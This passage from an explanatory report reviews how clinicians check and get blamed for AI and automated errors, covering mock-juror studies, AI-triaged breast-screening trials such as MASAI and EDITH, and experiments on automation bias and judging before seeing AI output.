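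It could matter more in a criminal court. Toft and Gooderham discuss an anaesthetist who failed to notice that a patient's oxygen supply had been interrupted. The anaesthetist had barely slept and was working without the assistant he should have had, but the courts upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Involuntary automaticity would not be a complete defence, because criminal negligence can be inadvertent. But a jury might be more willing to acquit someone who had warned managers about the conditions.

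The argument is reasonable but would be hard to apply. A court would have to distinguish involuntary automaticity from ordinary inattention, and the main sign of both is a missed error. The defence also favours staff who think to send a warning, although a nurse who never sent one may have worked under the same conditions.

Official investigations can recognise bad conditions and still blame one member of staff more than the others. In 2006, a Glasgow cancer centre gave 15-year-old Lisa Norris 19 consecutive overdoses of radiation. The official report said that corporate failings had created the conditions for the mistakes and that managers shared the blame. It assigned most of the treatment planning staff's share of the blame to one planner.

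### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules an AI

When a radiologist and an AI system both examine a scan, jurors in a malpractice case have to decide how much the AI's answer should count against the radiologist. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied this decision in an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants considered malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

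These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often it does so | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Jurors judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had been right, and more leniently when it had made the same mistake. An AI that misses the same bleeds as the radiologist can therefore help the radiologist's defence, even though it is useless to the patient as a second check.

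The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI marks as clear that contain an abnormality. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right until they see such figures. The effect of the disclosure fits this explanation, although jurors may also have concluded that the bleed was hard to see.

A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, used a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a blood thinner. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. Of the 142 participants told about a single reading, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140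 (53%) told about a double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33.

The extra reading didn't help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but it made a large difference to how jurors judged the radiologist. This is the best evidence so far that an additional check can protect the checker without catching an error. The experiment didn't test whether a first reading without AI also catches more errors, though it might, because the radiologist has to form an opinion before seeing the AI's output.

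The study also can't show whether participants gave the radiologist credit for looking twice or for reaching an independent opinion before seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026), a news outlet on managed healthcare, notes that a double reading might not reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. The participants read a description of the case, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and deliberate.

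These results give radiologists a reason to accept an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing is too risky. If the radiologist dismisses a correct warning, the AI's result becomes evidence against them in court. If they accept a false one, the patient has an unnecessary scan and some anxious days. A hospital may add a human check so that somebody can overrule the AI, but the threat of a lawsuit discourages the radiologist from doing so.

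### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, points out that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human.

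Elish argues that aircraft regulators test whether the autopilot works but don't certify how it interacts with the pilot. If that interaction causes an accident, and the autopilot did everything its certificate required, only the pilot is left to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this argument to a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient shouldn't have. The nurse whose job is now to check the chatbot takes the blame for missing the mistake.

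Elish's evidence comes from case studies of well-known accidents and how the media covered them. It shows that this kind of blame occurs, but not how often. Experiments provide some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a human and an AI shared responsibility for an error, people placed more of it on the human, even when that meant blaming themselves. But it cites earlier research in which people readily blamed algorithms, sometimes more than they blamed humans for the same mistake, so the effect probably depends on the situation.

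In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, choosing from six actions each time. The researchers tested a support system that restricted which actions participants could take. The restrictions reduced participants' control but did not change how much responsibility they assigned to the AI or its developer, which is the mismatch between control and responsibility that Elish describes.

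The idea is easy to overuse, because some human checkers have plenty of control. A nurse who has the patient's record, enough time and the authority to reject the chatbot's advice, but approves it without reading it, deserves some of the blame. A nurse who can't see the record or has only a few seconds for each answer deserves less. In White's simulation, nurses caught none of the treatment decisions that were wrong for the patient but matched the paperwork. If a chatbot makes errors of that kind, requiring a nurse to sign off on its advice under similar conditions would give the hospital someone to blame but would probably catch very few of the errors.

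## Screening trials in which AI decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan

In most European breast screening programmes, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine every mammogram. This is called double reading. It resembles a nurse's double check because two people look for the same rare problem, but it is much easier to measure whether the second reader helps.

In double reading, each reader records whether to recall the woman for further tests. The programme therefore knows which readers noticed a problem, whereas a nurse's double check often leaves only two signatures. If the readers disagree, a third reader or a panel usually decides, which is called arbitration.

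Missed cancers also tend to be found later, whereas nobody may ever notice a wrong dose. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these tumours were too small to see at the screening or didn't exist yet, so not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. But in a randomised trial, both groups should have about the same number of such unavoidable cases, so a large difference in interval cancers points to a difference in the reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that interval cancers are typically more aggressive, so counting them measures harm more closely than counting wrong doses does.

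### What a second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of records on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but arbitration reduced this to 4.08%. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had noticed.

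The second reader found one extra cancer for about every 1,280 second readings, and the programme recalled fewer women than the first reader would have alone. The second reader improved both results only because of arbitration, which removed many false alarms.

The cancers that only the second reader noticed were less dangerous on average. Of these, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk duct), compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive ones were smaller (14.2 mm across on average, compared with 16.7 mm) and less likely to have reached the lymph nodes. Finding them early may save some lives, but it may also lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis).

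The formula for dependence between two checkers gives a rough idea of how often the readers missed the same cancers. In the English programme, double reading found about 82.5% of the cancers that came to light within three years of screening. If the second reader alone noticed 8.9% of the cancers found, then the first reader noticed about 75% of all the cancers, and the second caught only 30% of those the first missed. This implies a dependence of about 0.6, slightly above THERP's high level of 0.5.

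That estimate is probably too high, because some of the missed cancers were impossible for anyone to see. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI system Transpara correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. If those were the only ones a person could have seen, the dependence would be about 0.45, close to the figure for the pairs of nurses in the 2026 simulation trial.

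### Whether the second reader should see the first decision

English screening software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. It did so for about a third of 1.1 million women screened between 2012 and 2014. When the first reader had chosen to recall a woman, second readers agreed 67% of the time if they could see that decision and 61% if they couldn't. When the first reader had found nothing, seeing the decision made almost no difference. Either way, second readers chose to recall about 2.3% of the women in this group who were at their first screening.

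Seeing the first reader's decision therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to repeat false alarms, but not misses. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 4.16% when they could. They found cancer in 0.88% and 0.86% of women respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is a little surprising, since the danger when checking insulin is that a colleague hears "5 units" and accepts it even though it is wrong. The closest equivalent in screening is a second reader who sees that the first found nothing. Perhaps knowing the first result has so little effect because readers expect a normal scan anyway.

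The comparison wasn't randomised. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader worked blind, although first readers had no earlier decision to see in either case. Part of the difference in recalls may therefore come from differences between centres.

In the Dutch programme, Klompenhouwer and colleagues found a larger benefit from blind reading. Double reading caught 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% when they didn't. The Dutch programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman the readers disagreed about for more tests, whereas in England a disagreement led to a third opinion. The value of an independent check therefore depends partly on what happens when the two people disagree.

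### How the MASAI trial chose between one reader and two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether most scans need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

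Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two. The developers had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of scans should get each one, but only 7.2% of the Swedish scans scored 10. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

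Radiologists could see the score in their worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks until radiologists turned them on, which they were instructed to do only at the end of their own reading. They were also instructed to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

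Sixteen radiologists took part, most of them very experienced. They knew which group each scan belonged to, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

### What MASAI established

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, published the final results on interval cancers in January 2026. In the table, sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who received a normal result. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

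| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% less work |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% (2.0 to 2.2) | 1.9% (1.8 to 2.1) | Ratio 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
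| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | p = 0.88 |

MASAI tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case a 20% increase in interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the ratio was an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly established non-inferiority.

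In the trial, the AI group had 82 interval cancers, 12% fewer per woman screened than the other group, which had 93. This does not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, because two counts of this size would often differ by a dozen or so by chance even if the methods were equally good.

Some descriptions of the trial claim more than this. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately calls the reduction nonsignificant.

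The confidence interval is also wide. At the Swedish rates, the trial is consistent with anything from about 1,200 fewer interval cancers to about 600 more in a country that screens two million women a year.

The evidence that AI-supported screening detects more cancers is much stronger. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers than those in the standard double-reading group and recalled 83 more women, or just over one extra recall for each extra cancer. The AI group used about 180 readings for each cancer found, compared with about 420 under standard double reading.

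The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening caught, where known cancers are those it caught plus the interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. If all 76 extra cancers that screening caught in the AI group would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11.

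Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, or later still, or never. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm raises the sensitivity figure without helping patients. Hernström and colleagues think overdiagnosis was limited, because the AI group had no more low-grade cancers in situ than the other group. However, the largest increase in invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from the next screening round would help settle how much overdiagnosis there was, since cancers found early should be missing from that round.

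MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country. The radiologists may also have improved as they got used to the software. The increase in detection was about 20% after the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to trust the AI more as they saw the results of their recalls. That would be good as long as the AI was accurate enough to justify the trust.

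### Why a primed check performed well

Screening in MASAI found more cancers with far fewer readings, even though the radiologists could see the AI's score before forming an opinion. Checks primed in this way are expected to work less well. They showed little benefit on the Sydney wards, and wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists.

One reason is that the AI's score adds information, because it comes from a separate examination of the image. The score can be wrong, but it doesn't just repeat what the radiologist already knows. By contrast, a nurse who tells a colleague "this is 5 units" conveys only the belief that the colleague needs to check.

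The score may also have countered the low-prevalence effect, since a radiologist who sees a score of 10 knows that the scan is much more likely than most to contain cancer. Hernström and colleagues tried to create what they call a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists are more suspicious of high-scoring scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring ones.

The order of work may also have helped. Radiologists were supposed to finish reading the image before turning on the AI's marks, so the marks could point out something they had missed without directing the whole search.

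The AI also directed a larger share of the readings to the scans most likely to contain cancer. Scans that scored 10 received about 13% of the initial readings, compared with 7% if two radiologists had read every scan. But those scans would also have had two readers under the standard procedure, so extra readings can't explain the extra cancers found. The work saved came from sending the other scans to a single radiologist. The gain in detection must have come from the information the AI provided, or from how radiologists looked at a scan once they knew its score.

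The radiologists often overruled the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans it put in its highest-risk category, although they had been instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they hadn't overruled it, there would have been several hundred more recalls.

MASAI doesn't prove that priming is harmless, because no group used the AI's triage without seeing its scores. Radiologists might have done even better if the score had stayed hidden until they had read the scan. It's also harder to tell whether low scores misled anyone, because if a radiologist is less careful after seeing a score of 2 and misses a tumour, the record shows only a normal result. When a radiologist dismisses a false alarm, the disagreement is recorded.

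Lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, is a possible example. It was the only main type of invasive cancer that radiologists found less often in the AI group, with 31 cases against 40. The ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.48 to 1.23), so the difference may well be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI gives lobular cancers lower scores, but an earlier study of past scans didn't support the idea.

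### Trials that hid the AI's answer or removed the human reader

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, kept the AI's check independent. Two radiologists and an AI system examined each scan, and the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results while reading. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to a meeting where two radiologists could see all the information. The researchers could then compare different combinations of readers on the same women.

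*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such studies, reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.09). This suggests that an AI system can replace the second reader without reducing the number of cancers found, but the 4% gain was much smaller than the 29% gain in MASAI.

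Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI may have gained more because its radiologists could use the AI's information while reading. If so, showing radiologists the AI's answer worked better than hiding it, although nurses are usually advised to do the opposite when double-checking. But the two trials also used different software, which could explain the difference instead.

Larger studies without randomisation have also reported gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. It also reports that detection in the Danish programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while reading work fell by a third. These studies show that AI support can work in everyday screening, but differences in the women, radiologists or scans may have affected the results.

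Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled five such studies and found a 22% increase in detection (interval 8% to 37%). Three trials with randomised or paired designs gave an increase of 13%, but the interval ran from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI for triage or as a second reader, but not as a replacement for radiologists. They also found that the accuracy of AI systems varied so much between studies that a programme should test a system on its own scans before using it.

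A Spanish trial went further than MASAI and tested a strategy in which no human reads the lowest-risk scans. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared this strategy with standard double reading on the same 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, scans that the software rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because the trial used both strategies on every woman, two people still read the scans that the software rated low-risk.

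The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It increased cancer detection by 15.2% (interval 6.6% to 24.4%), from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls also rose, by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the recall rate rising from 4.8% to 5.5% but wrongly says the strategy passed the test.

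That is about seven more recalls for each extra cancer, much the same ratio as in the standard readings. Whether this is acceptable depends on how a programme weighs an early diagnosis against the anxiety and cost of seven more recalls. Detection and recall both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast.

The total also combines gains and losses. AI support helped radiologists find more cancers in the scans they read, so a programme could detect more cancers overall even if the AI wrongly cleared some that any radiologist would have noticed. Those misses might be harder to defend to a patient, and the researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

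*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which Moshina and colleagues applied an AI system to 30,724 past tomosynthesis scans. If radiologists had read only the scans it rated high-risk, they would have read about 70% fewer scans and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. This is a projection from past scans, so it can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every scan they read was high-risk.

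### What the EDITH trial will test

The NHS began recruiting for a much larger trial in November 2026. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets out three ways of reading scans:

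- Two human readers examine each scan without AI, as they do now.
- One human reader examines the scan, and the AI then looks for cancers that the reader may have missed.
- The AI examines the scan first. One person reads it if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two people read it if the likelihood is high. They can see the AI's rating, and scans with a very high score always go to arbitration.

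About 30 centres will each use all three methods, switching between them by clinic day in random order. Every scan will have at least one human reader, so EDITH won't test the Spanish strategy of having AI alone read some scans.

MASAI tested only triage. EDITH will test both triage and AI as the second reader, and will compare each with standard double reading in the same programme. The human reader knows the AI's answer from the start in triage, but not when the AI reads second. Comparing the two methods will therefore give some evidence on priming, but it won't isolate the effect, because the methods also differ in how many people read the high-risk scans.

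EDITH will randomly assign one of several AI systems to each centre. Near the end of the trial, researchers will also run the competing systems on scans from the trial to see which works best with each make of machine. MASAI used only Transpara, so it couldn't show whether its results depended on that system. It also didn't record ethnicity, whereas EDITH will compare results by ethnicity, age, breast density and socioeconomic status.

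The main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers will regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Counting interval cancers will take longer, because British women normally attend screening every three years. The final analysis will wait until the women have had another screening or more than three years of follow-up. It should also show whether a later screening would have found the extra cancers anyway.

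### Tiering by probability and tiering by harm

MASAI used the probability of finding cancer to decide which scans a second radiologist would read. A hospital that requires a second nurse to check every dose of intravenous insulin decides instead by how much harm a mistake would do, however unlikely the mistake is. Its list of high-alert medications creates a risk tier, a class of decisions that get the same amount of checking because their stakes are similar.

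Sorting scans by the probability of cancer makes sense in screening because the stakes are fairly similar from one scan to the next. A missed cancer is serious for any woman, so a second reader helps most where cancer is most likely. Some cancers are much more aggressive than others, but neither the AI nor the radiologist can identify the type before a biopsy.

Drug errors vary far more in the harm they do than errors in reading scans. A nurse may be more likely to make a mistake with a vitamin tablet than with an insulin infusion, but the insulin mistake can kill. If a hospital had a second nurse check wherever errors were most likely, it could spend much of its checking time on mistakes that do little harm. Choosing what to check only by harm can also waste a second check on a dangerous drug that staff almost never get wrong.

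The two methods also fail in different ways. A nurse can tell that a drug is on the high-alert list by reading its name, and a wrong dose doesn't change that. In MASAI, the AI's own score determined how much human checking each scan got. If the AI failed to recognise a cancer, it would usually give the scan a low score, so one radiologist would read it instead of two, and that radiologist would also see the reassuring score.

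MASAI limited this danger by having at least one radiologist read every scan, and the interval cancers suggest that this worked about as well as double reading. Under the Spanish strategy, no radiologist reads the scans the AI rates lowest. Screening programmes could test this strategy in routine use by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI cleared, since a sample chosen by the AI's score would leave out most of its mistakes.

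The same score can't be used unchanged for other AI tasks. MASAI's threshold applies to one type of error, in a population where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has a detectable cancer. An AI system that drafts both appointment letters and chemotherapy orders might make fewer mistakes in the orders, but a hospital would still have good reason to check the orders more carefully because those mistakes could do more harm.

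## Experiments on how well people catch errors made by AI

A doctor who approves a chemotherapy order drafted by an AI system is usually doing a primed check, with the AI replacing the first nurse. Researchers can measure how many errors such checkers catch by planting errors in the AI's output or by using questions whose answers they already know.

### How many AI errors people catch

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

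*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

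Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones. They asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with citations, and could change their own. CORA searches medical texts and writes its answers with Meta's Llama 4 Scout model.

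*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice an AI breaking down. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

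The most realistic task was a spoken consultation with a simulated patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 of these consultations. In a randomly selected group of consultations, the doctor saw suggestions from an assistant that used GPT-4o. In the rest, the assistant ran without showing the doctor its suggestions, so the researchers still knew what it would have suggested. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

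| Task | AI answers that were wrong | Result when the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 12 of 40 | 19.8% rated correctly | 79.7% when the AI was right |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 12 of 40 | 45.5% rated correctly | 82.3% when the AI was right |
| Written cases | 3 of 6 | 76.1% diagnosed correctly, counting all six cases | 90.5% with no planted errors |
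| Dermatology questions | 92 of 736 | 34% answered correctly | 52% before seeing the AI's answer |
| Heart sounds, last ten | 10 of 10 | 58% classified correctly | Higher without the AI |
| Simulated consultations | The assistant's own errors | 55.8% gave the AI's wrong diagnosis | 38.8% when they couldn't see it |

The dermatology percentages can be calculated from the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors chose the right answer in 48 of those 92 before seeing CORA's answer, and in only 31 afterwards.

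The result for the written cases combines cases where the AI advice was correct with three where it contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the doctors got about 62% of those cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors. The control group received correct AI advice, so the trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

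In the simulated consultations, doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time when they saw it and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden from them. These were hard cases, and the doctor and the AI often made the same mistake independently, as two nurses can. Without the hidden condition, readers might have attributed the whole 55.8% to the AI's influence. The difference of 17 percentage points could also be due to chance, since the odds ratio of 2.08 has an interval from 0.89 to 5.19.

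People who review text or scores written by an AI miss many errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

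Across these experiments, people caught about one-fifth to three-fifths of the AI's errors. Nurses working alone caught 66% of planted errors in the March 2026 simulation trial, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. In most of the experiments, the AI's error rate was unrealistically high. A radiologist using a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans would probably stop trusting it within a few weeks.

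One trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied an AI's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received help from a chatbot before seeing a patient. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these specialists' notes from those written without the chatbot. It did little better than guessing, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. But if a doctor accepted one wrong suggestion in 50, the notes as a whole would look much the same.

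### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias has several causes, which call for different remedies. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in which people have limited attention and give less of it to checking an automated system that is usually right. This is much like social loafing, where people make less effort because they rely on a colleague.

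The AI's answer can also act as an anchor that pulls later judgements towards it, as "5 units" does in a primed check of insulin. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI marks. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features that resembled an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with these false marks as unremarkable when they couldn't see the marks, and 23% when they could. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

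Experience gave less protection in Dratsch's study, where very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the scans correctly after a wrong suggestion. The two results may not conflict, since the aneurysm study had only nine readers. Readers can also check the specific spot marked on a scan, whereas a bare rating doesn't show them where to look.

People sometimes check AI output in ways that can't reveal the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent on programming tasks and recorded where they looked. Some of the agent's programs failed visibly, while others contained defects that produced no warning. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the problem, or saw the evidence and misread it. Telling them to pay more attention may achieve little,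 because they need to know what to test.

Another common explanation is that fluent writing makes omissions hard to notice. This seems plausible, especially for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. If the note leaves out an allergy, nothing in the wording alerts the doctor. Three earlier audits found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of scribes' errors. *One note in three* (2026), which audited 565 notes from three commercial products, found 23%, and showed that such counts depend heavily on the standard the auditors apply.

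The evidence that people overlook omissions more than other errors is weak. The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as they caught false statements. Fox and colleagues found that omissions were harder to catch only when AI models did the reviewing. Given a flawed note and a perfect one, the AI reviewers scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time if it contained false or altered information, but 50% to 63% of the time if something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The doctors in Biro's study may have noticed omissions because they knew what a reply about a new medicine should contain, or they may have read too quickly to catch many errors of either kind.

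The AI reviewers did better when Fox and colleagues had them list the facts in the conversation and look for each one in the note, rather than asking them whether anything was missing. The better of two versions of this method flagged 37% of the notes that had an omission and 6% of the perfect notes. Nobody seems to have tried it with doctors, but it resembles the armband item on the checklist that helped White's nurses.

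Agreeing with the AI takes less effort than disagreeing with it. For example, a doctor who rejects an AI's draft has to write a better one. The experts in *EduPanel* noticed many of the planted errors but seldom acted on them. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% after seeing a correct one.

The same gap appeared among trainee radiologists in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. When given a misleading AI estimate of a patient's risk, they often still put the breast scan in the correct category, but in 19.4% of those cases they then chose the treatment plan that matched the AI's wrong estimate. A study that counts only whether people notice errors will therefore overstate how many errors they stop.

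### Whether to judge the case before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's answer anchors people's judgment, they should do better when they commit to their own answer first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it is the closest a person can come to an independent double check of an AI.

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether it helps people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before hearing the heart sound. The other half classified the sound on their own, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Judging first gave no overall benefit. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who judged first gave the correct final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

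That reversal may not mean much. Each group had only 24 people, and in the last block the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sound and its picture on the screen. More interestingly, among people who judged first, initial answers did not get less accurate as the experiment went on. These people had often classified the sound correctly, then abandoned their answer after seeing the AI's. Their self-confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because the researchers had told them it was 96% accurate. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had got worse.

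Other studies suggest that the harm from wrong AI answers can be small when people answer first, although none included a group that saw the AI's answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

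Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) changed their minds even less. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the threshold that mattered was 25%. In 560 estimates made with AI support, they moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct estimate in the other 38. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

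In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (summarised in *AI Consilium*, 2026), some doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors who used only conventional resources. So we can't yet recommend that doctors judge first on the grounds that it catches more errors. Judging first may still be worth the time in some settings, because it could preserve doctors' skills and it gives the hospital a record of how accurate they are without the AI.

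Having people judge before they see the AI's answer might be more useful if someone else settled disagreements, as breast screening programmes often arrange through arbitration. In all the studies where people answered first, the person who disagreed with the AI also decided who was right. In Chanda's study, the doctor was right and CORA was wrong in 48 decisions, and the doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Sending every disagreement to a colleague would have given that colleague all 48 to review, along with the 171 decisions in which CORA was right and the doctor was wrong. That would be a lot of work for the colleague, but probably worth the time.

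### Whether explanations, sources and warnings help

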